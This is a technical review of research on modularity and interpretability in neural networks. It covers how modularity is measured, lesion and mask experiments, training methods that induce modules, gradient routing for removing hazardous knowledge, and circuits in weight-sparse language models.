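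The 2021 version used 12 groups and added convolutional networks. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind. The MLPs and small convolutional networks were trained on MNIST, and the VGG networks, a larger convolutional design, were trained on CIFAR-10. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step.

| Network | Training | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Beat all 50 shuffles |
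|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP | dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | standard | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional | dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

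In the MLPs, pruning lowered the score and widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled versions, and dropout widened it further. This is odd, because dropout makes any particular input unreliable, which might be expected to make neurons spread their weights widely. Pruning did not help the small convolutional networks, which were consistently more modular than their shuffled versions only when trained with a penalty on large squared weights and left unpruned. The pruned VGG networks were far less modular than their shuffled versions without dropout and clearly more modular with it.

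Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Each scored as more modular than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but some margins were tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, and its shuffles averaged 4.185. A difference this small is statistically convincing but of little use to someone who wants to study one part of the network by itself.

Even the best MLPs in the table are far from separable. A score of 8.35 over 12 groups means about 70% of a typical group's link strength is in links to other groups, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The 2020 version described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

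The number of groups matters too. With two groups instead of 12, none of the pruned MLPs scored better than its shuffled versions. Some very low scores were artefacts that arose when a few neurons became almost entirely disconnected from the rest. The researchers discarded those networks and trained new ones.

Some evidence suggests that the groups are related to what a network learns. When MLPs had to add the values of two different digits shown side by side, their scores after pruning averaged 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffles. This task lets a network process each half separately before combining the results. When the two digits always matched and the network only had to name them, the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. However, networks that memorised 3,000 random images without dropout were also more modular than their shuffles in all ten runs, so a modular graph is not evidence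 that a network has learned anything sensible.

### Damaging one group at a time

Ablation can also test whether a whole group of neurons performs a distinct function. If it does, switching the group off should impair that function and leave others intact. Neuroscientists, who draw similar inferences from patients with brain injuries, call these lesion tests.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran lesion tests on image classifiers. They grouped neurons by spectral clustering, using either the weights or correlations between activations, and split each group by layer. They then zeroed all the weights into and out of one of the resulting groups at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they did the same to 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. This control is essential because removing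 50 neurons may reduce accuracy regardless of which 50 are chosen.

More groups than chance would predict were unusually important. In VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, removing a typical weight-based group reduced accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing a random set. But in the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing a typical weight-based group reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing a random set, even though a few groups were very important. Clustering can therefore find parts worth examining even when it doesn't divide the whole network into meaningful parts.

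The losses were hardly ever concentrated in particular classes. Hod and colleagues compared the class most harmed by each lesion with the class least harmed. The difference was reliably larger than for random sets in almost none of the conditions, and on average it was smaller.

The groups did have something in common at the level of image features. When the researchers generated images to excite all of a group's neurons at once, activation-based groups in the CIFAR-10 networks responded about twice as strongly to their images as random sets did to theirs. In VGG-16 the response was about 10 to 15% stronger. So a group may well detect related shapes or textures that many classes share, which would explain why damaging it does not remove one class. Hod and colleagues caution that their tests can flag groups that may have a function but cannot identify what that function is.

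### Learning a mask for each subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) start with a function and look for the weights it needs, rather than starting with a group of neurons and looking for its function, as a lesion test does. They also object to grouping neurons at all, because a neuron can carry signals for two functions while separate weights do the computing for each.

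One method for measuring modularity freezes a trained network and gives each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. It then trains only these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights. The result is a mask that either keeps or removes each weight. The mask can't rescale weights, because that could create a function the network never had. Applying the mask tests whether the kept weights are enough for the subtask. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, which tests whether the network can do the subtask without them.

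In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the answer. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in the layers between, so the network had specialised to some extent. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

Another network, a plain feedforward one, had to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. It learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights, although the sensible design would use one adder for both pairs. With a mask trained on the first pair, the network got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second, the same as guessing. With the mask inverted, it got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, separated the two more cleanly, scoring 2% on the first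 pair and 100% on the second with the mask inverted.

Duplicated functions are a drawback of this kind of modularity for an assessor, because carefully checking the first adder would give no assurance about the second, even though both do the same job.

Csordás and colleagues also found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that mattered mainly to one class. When they removed the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues saw almost no class-specific damage, but they removed whole neurons grouped without regard to class, whereas Csordás and colleagues used masks to search for individual weights specific to a class.

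That search is also a weakness, because training a mask can find a subnetwork that performs well even inside a network with random weights, so the mask itself may supply part of the function. Béna and Goodman checked for this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

### Why structure and function can part

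Béna and Goodman built small networks whose structural modularity they could set exactly, to see whether specialisation followed. Each network had two modules of 100 neurons, and each module received an image of one digit. The network had to report the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each module could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

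Every neuron had connections to all the neurons in its own module. Between modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections existed. The researchers measured structure with Q, a common score equal to the share of connections inside modules minus the share that random rewiring would put there. With N neurons in each module, there are 2N² connections inside modules and 2pN² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would put half inside. This gives

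Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the two modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 when they are separate.

The researchers measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output layer to see which digit it could recover from each module, trained a mask for each digit and counted how many of its weights lay in each module, and checked whether a module's activations stayed similar when only the other module's digit changed. The retraining and activation measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between modules were present. The mask measure rose earlier but stayed fairly low until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, which looks quite modular, the modules showed little or no specialisation.

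The number of connections makes this less surprising. At a Q of 0.35, p is about 0.18, so each module has nearly 1,800 connections to the other. The task only requires the modules to share one bit, but they can share much more through that many connections. Even at a Q of 0.49, each module has about 100 connections to the other.

Béna and Goodman (2025) later used modules of 25 neurons in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* and replaced some of the measures, including the loss recorded after removing a module. Specialisation was again weak even when Q exceeded 0.4. It was stronger when modules were small, when few connections joined them, and when each module had its own input. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since a module could then learn about one from the other.

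Specialisation also changed while a network was running. If many connections joined the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information. A module that tested as specialised at one step could therefore have lost that specialisation by the next.

These are toy networks, and one bit is an unusually small amount to communicate. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the threshold might be different for tasks that require more. But the result shows that a high structural score doesn't guarantee separate functions. Separate functions can also exist without a high score, because they can use different weights that pass through the same neurons. An assessor would need both structural and functional evidence.

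### Measurements on transformers

Transformers are harder to turn into a graph, because every component takes its input from the same residual stream. Several 2026 studies use attention heads instead of neurons as the nodes. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compare structural and functional links between pairs of attention heads. The structural link is calculated from the weights and measures how strongly the earlier head's output could affect the later head through the residual stream. The functional link is the correlation between the sizes of the two heads' outputs over a large sample of text. Before calculating this correlation, they remove the effect of the stream's overall size, which would otherwise make heads look related just because they share an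 input.

Across all pairs of heads, the correlation between the strength of their structural link and how often they were active together was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M, another small language model. A correlation close to 1 would mean that heads with strong structural links were also active together. The correlation varied with depth. In Pythia it was 0.40 in the earliest third of the network and slightly negative in the last, but in GPT-2 Small it was 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds. In the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.17 early in the network to 0.01 near the output. Structural links were therefore a poor guide to joint activity in most of these models, though two heads can be active together without either affecting the other.

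Grouping heads by activity worked better. Li and colleagues compared their groups for GPT-2 Small with a known circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. Depending on the measure of activity, 81% or 85% of the heads fell in the main group for their role, compared with 70% for a network with random weights. A stricter measure, which also accounts for how well the groups separate different roles, gave 0.37 to 0.41, compared with 0.05 for the random network. The groups contain information about function, but the analysis leaves out the MLP blocks, and therefore all the neurons.

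Two other studies take a similar approach. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) computes modularity scores for graphs of interacting heads, and *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) relates the pattern of joint activity among heads to how well models reason.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the neurons of Qwen2.5 models and a collection of text samples into modules at the same time, so that each module's neurons are strongly active on its own samples. Their algorithm also favours modules of similar size. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 20.8 on this combined objective, compared with 12.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. Those methods were not designed for the objective, and beating them does not show that the algorithm would score higher on real data than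 on shuffled data. The algorithm also has to put every neuron in exactly one module, so its modules would not overlap in any model. Yu and colleagues note that earlier researchers, who looked for the neurons active in particular functions, found sets that overlapped considerably.

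## Training networks to form modules

Ordinary training rewards a network only for right answers, so any modules that form are by-products and usually weak. Several methods change the training to produce stronger modules. Some add a term to the training loss and let the modules emerge, while in others a designer decides beforehand what each part will do.

### Penalising long connections

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of an ordinary artificial network, along with all their connections, does not change what the network computes. The neurons have no physical positions, so no connection is longer or needs more resources than another. In a brain, long connections take up space and use energy. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture that this is why brains are more modular than artificial networks, and they imitate this constraint with a method called Brain-Inspired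 Modular Training.

The method lays the neurons out on a flat sheet, one row per layer. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

where the sum runs over all the weights, |w| is the size of a weight and d is the length of its connection. Biases get a similar penalty. The length is

d = A|x − x′| + y

where x and x′ are the two neurons' positions along their rows, from 0 to 1, and y is the distance between rows. In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and y was 0.1. A connection straight to the next row then has a length of 0.1, and one from end to end has a length of 2.1, so it costs 21 times as much for the same weight. If A were 0, all connections would be equally long, and the penalty would make the network sparse without grouping its neurons.

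Small adjustments to the weights can leave two strongly connected neurons stuck at opposite ends of their rows. Every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each one with the others in its row. It makes the swap that shortens the connections most. These swaps don't affect the network's outputs.

Liu and colleagues tried this on small problems whose structure they already knew. One network learned two formulas with no inputs in common, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and split into two separate modules, one for each formula. Another learned the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). Only one neuron remained in use in one of its layers, and its activation closely tracked the quantity under the square root. A network that separated two interlocking crescents of points ended up with six useful hidden neurons, few enough for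 the researchers to write the whole network as a formula.

Visible modules were not always independent. A network that learned addition modulo 59 (like adding hours on a 59-hour clock) formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting. An assessor could see the three modules in the diagram but couldn't approve them one at a time, because the answers depend on all three. The diagram of a small transformer clearly showed which neurons were in use, but the number that the network had to infer was spread across several of them.

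Accuracy fell slightly on handwritten digits, from 98.5% to 98.0%, and stayed at 100% on the crescents and modular addition. The error on the distance formula rose about elevenfold, though from a very low level.

Two other weaknesses matter more for safety. The diagrams show each weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size, so small weights are too thin to see and the networks look sparser than they are. The wiring is also unstable. When the researchers added noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights, the modules stayed mostly in place, but the connections in the later layers changed noticeably. Different random starts gave different numbers of modules, which suggests that the structure is not stable across retraining.

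### Rewarding separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, do without the geometry. They divide each layer's neurons into k equal blocks before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside the blocks. For the weights w between two layers, they define clusterability as

C = (sum of w² inside clusters) / (sum of all w²)

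and training minimises

prediction error − λC

The blocks are arbitrary. The researchers tried to choose better ones with spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used on trained networks, but the advantage disappeared during training.

With k clusters, a random arrangement of weights scores about 1/k. With four clusters, the language model Pythia-70M scored 0.24 before fine-tuning and 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly while scoring 1 in every component, and its internal patterns suggested that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

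The clusters are less separate than a score of 0.97 suggests, because squaring the weights makes small ones count for very little. With four clusters, there are three times as many possible connections between clusters as inside them. If all the connections inside clusters were equally strong, and so were all those between clusters, then at Pythia's score a connection between clusters would be about a ninth as strong as one inside. Together, the connections between clusters would make up about a quarter of the total strength. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks, modules showed little specialisation even when only 15% of connections ran between them.

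Golechha and colleagues ran each cluster alone to see whether it was sufficient for a task, then switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The first version of the paper concluded that clustered models learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The later version, which added the language model Gemma and a set of chemistry questions, still reported that clustered models form smaller circuits, but found that they showed no more task specialisation than ordinary ones.

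In tests on GPT-2, the researchers looked at text samples that the model predicted correctly with all four clusters switched on. About 30% of these samples needed more than one cluster in an ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with only about 1% in the clustered model. The lower figure does not by itself show that the clusters specialised, because for many samples in the clustered model any of three clusters was enough alone, which makes those clusters redundant. The clusters also covered only the MLP blocks, so the attention layers could contribute to the predictions whichever cluster was on.

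Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size in small image classifiers. For each class, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute and counted the parameters left. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered network. They did not repeat this on the language models because removing connections one by one takes a lot of computation. They report no loss of overall performance on the tasks they tried. Someone examining a clustered network would therefore have less to search, but could not assume that one function sits in one cluster.

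### Modules in a policy that acts

Reinforcement learning trains a network, called a policy, to choose actions by rewarding it for success. A module in a policy is easier to test than one in a classifier, because researchers can disable it and watch what the policy stops doing. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) tested modules this way in small policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

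They kept the idea of penalising long connections, and the exchanges of neurons, but replaced the penalty with

λ Σ log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1)

where dₛ is a constant slightly smaller than the shortest possible connection. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. Under the earlier penalty, two weights of 1 cost the same as one weight of 2 over the same distance. If the distance factor is 1, the logarithmic penalty charges 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single one. After training with the penalty, the researchers removed the smallest weights and trained the remaining ones without it.

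The policies had to move through small grids. In some tasks they had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions. In another they had to reach the correct one of two keys. Separate modules emerged for movement along different axes. In the obstacle tasks, these modules became fully independent when the penalty was strong. In the key task, both modules always used the input that identified the correct key, because neither could function without it.

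Soligo and colleagues then automated the search for modules. The Louvain method, a standard way of finding groups in a graph, moves points between groups to increase Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used. It works poorly on neural networks, where one input often feeds many neurons and a module stretches across several layers. It tends to lump inputs together and split long modules.

The extended version leaves the inputs out at first and later attaches each to the group it is most strongly connected to. It does this once using the weights and once using correlations between activations. It then merges neighbouring groups found from the weights as long as this raises the sum of two scores. Isolation is the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside the group, and the match score measures how well the groups match those found from activations. Merging raised isolation by 17%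 and the match score by 34% compared with the standard method.

To disable a module, the researchers replaced all its parameters with −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in a policy for the three-dimensional task, and up and down moves by 95% in one for the key task. Part of this effect follows from the wiring, because a module includes the outputs for its own actions. A more informative result is that the share of actions that ended in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks, so the rest of the policy still made sensible decisions.

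Reversing the sign of every parameter in the module was much more harmful than disabling it, which shows that a fault inside a module can be far worse than losing the module. In the key task, up and down moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. With the module disabled, the ratio fell to 9 to 1, and with its signs reversed, there were 103 failures for every success.

Separation was also less complete in a key-task policy trained with a weaker penalty. Disabling one module cut its moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut its moves by only 42%.

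By the time modules emerged, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer. The networks had shrunk to about a tenth of their original size or less, which makes them easier to inspect. However, few manufacturers would accept that drop in success rate in a safety function.

The most practical result came from a policy for the video game Pong, which formed only one module. The diagram showed a strong connection from the input for the opponent's paddle position. The opponent always followed the ball, so its paddle indicated where the ball was, but this clue would fail against an opponent with a different strategy. Some of these sparse policies won every point, so testing them against the usual opponent would not have revealed the problem. Soligo and colleagues removed the input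 and retrained the policy with only a minor loss in performance. Other researchers had already found the same flaw by a different method, but the diagram made it easy to see.

### Experts behind a gate

A designer can also build the modules in from the start. A gated modular network has several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that selects which of them handles each input. Mixture-of-experts language models use the same idea on a large scale.

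A wrong answer from a gated modular network has two possible sources. Either the gate selected the wrong expert, or the right expert made an error. Telling these apart can help an investigator, but only if the gate divides the work in a way that people understand. *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* found that such networks can be interpretable but that the usual designs and training methods do not guarantee it.

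*Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) explains one reason experts may not specialize in sensible groups of examples, using networks that classify handwritten digits. The gate determines which expert trains on each example. If it starts with a poor division of the digits, each expert gets better at its own odd mixture, which reinforces the gate's early choices. When researchers first trained five experts on sensible groups of digits, the gate learned to pick the right one. The designer therefore needs to know a good division beforehand, which may be realistic for, say, day and night landings.

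### One module per class

Software engineers want to reuse or replace parts of a network separately, as they can with parts of a program. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes a way to split a trained image classifier into one yes-or-no classifier per class, with a small loss of accuracy. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extends this to networks that process sequences.

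The *Modular Deep Learning* project, which grew out of this work, aims to give each module a contract that defines what it should output for given inputs. Engineers could then tell which module had failed. The contracts would also restore some of the traceability of conventional software.

Modules cut from an ordinary network usually share many weights, so Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, train for separation. Their method, MODA, minimises

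L = L_CE + αL_aff + βL_dis + γL_com

L_CE is the ordinary classification error. L_aff is low when images of the same class activate similar neurons, and L_dis is low when images of different classes activate different neurons. L_com penalises total activation, so that each class uses few neurons. After training, the module for a class consists of the neurons active on at least 90% of its images.

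Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with three earlier methods by splitting networks into modules and recombining these into classifiers for some or all of the classes. These are the averages for VGG16, with sizes and overlaps given as shares of the full network's weights.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Module size, CIFAR-10 | Overlap of two modules, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
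| Ordinary network, left whole | 95.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| MwT | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% | 50.5% |

The comparison puts MwT at a disadvantage, because its designers intended users to retrain the reassembled network. Even so, MODA's modules are very small and lose almost no accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers gave weak networks a module from a stronger one. Accuracy on the class that the module handles rose by 12 percentage points on average, and accuracy on the other classes did not fall overall.

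The average overlap does not show how much sharing varied by layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, pairs of modules shared more than 99% of the weights in the first three layers and under 0.15% in the last three convolutional layers. If those early layers handle glare badly, for example, every class may be affected, and replacing one module would not fix the problem. An assessor would have to examine the shared layers as a separate component.

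Accuracy is also a weak check on whether the modules still behave like the original network. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate can disagree on as many as one image in ten. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test: the reassembled network must almost always agree with the original near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the predicted class. The modules must also differ enough from one another, and each must be smaller than the whole, since otherwise a full copy of the network would pass.

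Language models mostly passed, but image models often failed. Lee and colleagues suggest that many visual tasks may be impossible to split. That would be a problem for cars and aircraft, where much of the learned software processes camera images. When a split passed, the smaller modules made formal verification faster.

### Sending chosen data to chosen neurons

A designer may want to be able to remove only one function from a network, such as knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network learns such things. During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would affect the error. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. Where the mask is 0, the example has no influence on the weight, so a designer can confine what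 the network learns from biology texts to a few chosen neurons and later delete those neurons.

Early versions made models perform worse. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method hurt performance "a lot" in a small language model trained on children's stories. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar attempt to confine memorised text to particular neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed. The longer it trained, the more removing them damaged the rest of the model, which had come to depend on them.

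Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in a way that addresses this dependence. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted subject and sort the training data into three groups:

- Text that is clearly about the unwanted subject updates only the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly about something else passes through the network with the reserved part set to zero, so the rest learns to work without it.
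- Text that the classifier is unsure about trains the whole network normally.

After training, they permanently set the reserved part to zero. The third group matters because labels are never perfect. If the unwanted text is instead filtered out of the data, any text the filter misses can update the whole network. With gradient routing, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mainly updates the reserved part, probably because that part already handles the subject. In models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, the leakage into other neurons shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

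In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model did worse on biology than one trained on filtered data when the two performed equally well on other subjects. Training on general knowledge was 6% slower. The removal was also hard to undo. Restoring the model to an ordinary model's level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million when a standard method had suppressed the knowledge after training. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million.

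*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that already contain hazardous knowledge. The researchers freeze everything except the experts and their routers. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, while general text updates only the original ones, with the removable experts blocked. The original experts gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because nothing in their training maintains it.

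With gradient routing, an assessor knows which part of the network performs one function, and can test this simply by deleting that part and measuring what the network can still do. The method doesn't explain how the function works. The designer also has to name the function and find examples of it before training, so the method can't isolate a behaviour that nobody expected.

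## Training language models with almost all weights at zero

Weight-sparse training limits how many connections a network can have and selects the useful ones during training. Unlike gradient routing, it does not need a designer to assign functions to parts of the network. Gao and colleagues published their sparse language models in November 2025 and presented them at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

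### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2 that predict the next token of Python code. Larger OpenAI models generated all 35 billion tokens in the full dataset, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

Each training step has two parts. A standard optimiser first adjusts every weight to reduce the prediction error. The algorithm then keeps the k largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

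W ← top-k(W + ΔW)

where W is the matrix and ΔW is the optimiser's adjustment. Suppose k is 2 and the adjustment leaves four weights at 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1. The algorithm keeps the first two and zeroes the others. A zeroed connection can come back, because the optimiser still calculates an adjustment for it at every step. It returns if the adjustment makes it one of the largest.

Training starts with a dense network, and k, the number of nonzero weights allowed, falls steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The limit also applies to biases and to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as input to the network. Gao and colleagues exempted one component, a dense table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. The table is easy to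 understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

The models keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in each layer. This mild activation sparsity made circuits smaller for a given level of performance, but stronger activation sparsity eventually worsened the trade-off between circuit size and performance.

### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

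To test whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. In another, the model has to continue with ".add" if a variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. Others involve choosing the right indentation, or recognising from a file's name whether the program will read it or write to it.

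For each task, the researchers pruned the network to the smallest circuit that performed well enough. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation.

Gao and colleagues describe circuits in very fine detail. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component takes input from one entry of the residual stream or adds output to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They measure interpretability mainly by the average number of edges in a circuit across the tasks.

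By this measure, circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with the same loss on its training text. The gap was similar whatever level of task performance was required. In the opposite test, which removed the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

Some of the reduction in edges comes from the counting method. Pruning removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the surviving nodes counts as an edge. If ten units feed ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one with the same 20 units might have a dozen. Fewer edges are still easier for a person to follow.

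### Sparser models and wider models

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

For example, a matrix connecting 1,000 units to 1,000 others might have 10,000 nonzero weights, or ten per unit on average. If both layers double in width and the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the average falls to five. Any wiring that was possible in the narrower network is still possible in the wider one, along with many other arrangements. The wider network also has more units, so there is less reason for one unit to represent several things.

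More training was less helpful. Training on more tokens improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### A circuit that closes strings

Gao and colleagues spent about a day examining each of three circuits by hand. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple, so the three are not a fair sample of the 20.

The clearest circuit closes strings. It has 12 nodes and nine edges and depends on an attention head, which calculates a query, a key and a value for each token. To update the last token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and converts the matches into shares that add up to 1. It then averages the values, weighted by those shares.

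When the code contains an opening bracket and quote, the circuit works in four steps:

1. The embedding of the opening token puts a signal in the residual stream. Single and double quotes use different entries.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block combine these signals. One is a quote detector, with a positive output for either kind of quote. The other classifies the quote, with a positive output for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
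3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector's output as its key and the classifier's output as its value. The last token's query is always the same positive number, so the head attends mainly to the opening quote and copies its value to the last token.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double quote, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

A programmer might have designed it the same way. The researchers also checked what the nodes do outside the task. One node that encodes the quote type was positive inside double-quoted strings throughout the training data, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. This node was chosen as a good example, and some of the others did not have a single consistent meaning.

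The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. To understand everything these components do, an assessor would have to explain the other 32. The task also covers only strings that open immediately after a bracket, so the finding may not apply to other strings.

### A circuit that counts brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues used the circuit for this task to predict errors, which shows the practical value of understanding a mechanism.

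The embedding of an opening bracket puts a signal in three entries of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds these together to make a bracket detector. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token and simply averages the detector over the text so far. In simplified form, its output is

depth signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

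A second head, in layer 4, turns this depth signal into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the signal as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. If the signal is weak, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the signal is strong enough, the head's output makes the model predict two closing brackets.

The circuit can misjudge nesting depth because it averages over tokens, so the signal from the opening brackets weakens as a list gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives a signal of 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the circuit classifies both correctly. But if the nested list continues to 20 tokens with no new brackets, its signal also falls to 0.1, and the circuit treats it as flat.

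Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists. They tested the whole network, not just the extracted circuit, and it did fail. Its errors followed the strength of the depth signal. They also expected unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text to raise the average. When they put such brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one.

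Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they use a similar average, though they could fail for some other reason. Even so, the sparse model's circuit revealed a weakness in dense models whose internals nobody had analyzed.

This is the most encouraging result in the work for a safety assessor. A tester who tried only short lists would have seen no errors, but researchers could tell from the circuit which inputs to try next. The same reasoning could help with rare conditions in a driving or landing system, if researchers could find equally clear circuits there.

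The bracket circuit is messier than described above. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections, and rescaled two activations by hand to make up for parts they considered redundant. They warn that careless rescaling can hide superposition.

### Harder tasks and partial explanations

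The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the variable appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. The two heads use seven channels for this, with 100 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues believe this is how the model does the task, but consider the explanation only partial.

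On more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. A network may always benefit from a little superposition, or the models may not be wide enough. Their layers have thousands of units, while sparse autoencoders can have millions of features.

Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they are active. One node in the bracket task has three levels of activity, for text outside a list, in a list and in a list within a list. A label such as "detects lists" would not capture this. When the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy. Models with more nonzero weights generally worked better under this restriction, although models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits.

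OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the computation in these models remain uninterpreted. The existing interpretations are also disputed. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect what the full models compute.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. OpenAI released its sparse models, and Neuronpedia's *CircuitGPT-Python* (2026) lets anyone browse one of them neuron by neuron. Other researchers can therefore look for explanations that hold across all kinds of text.

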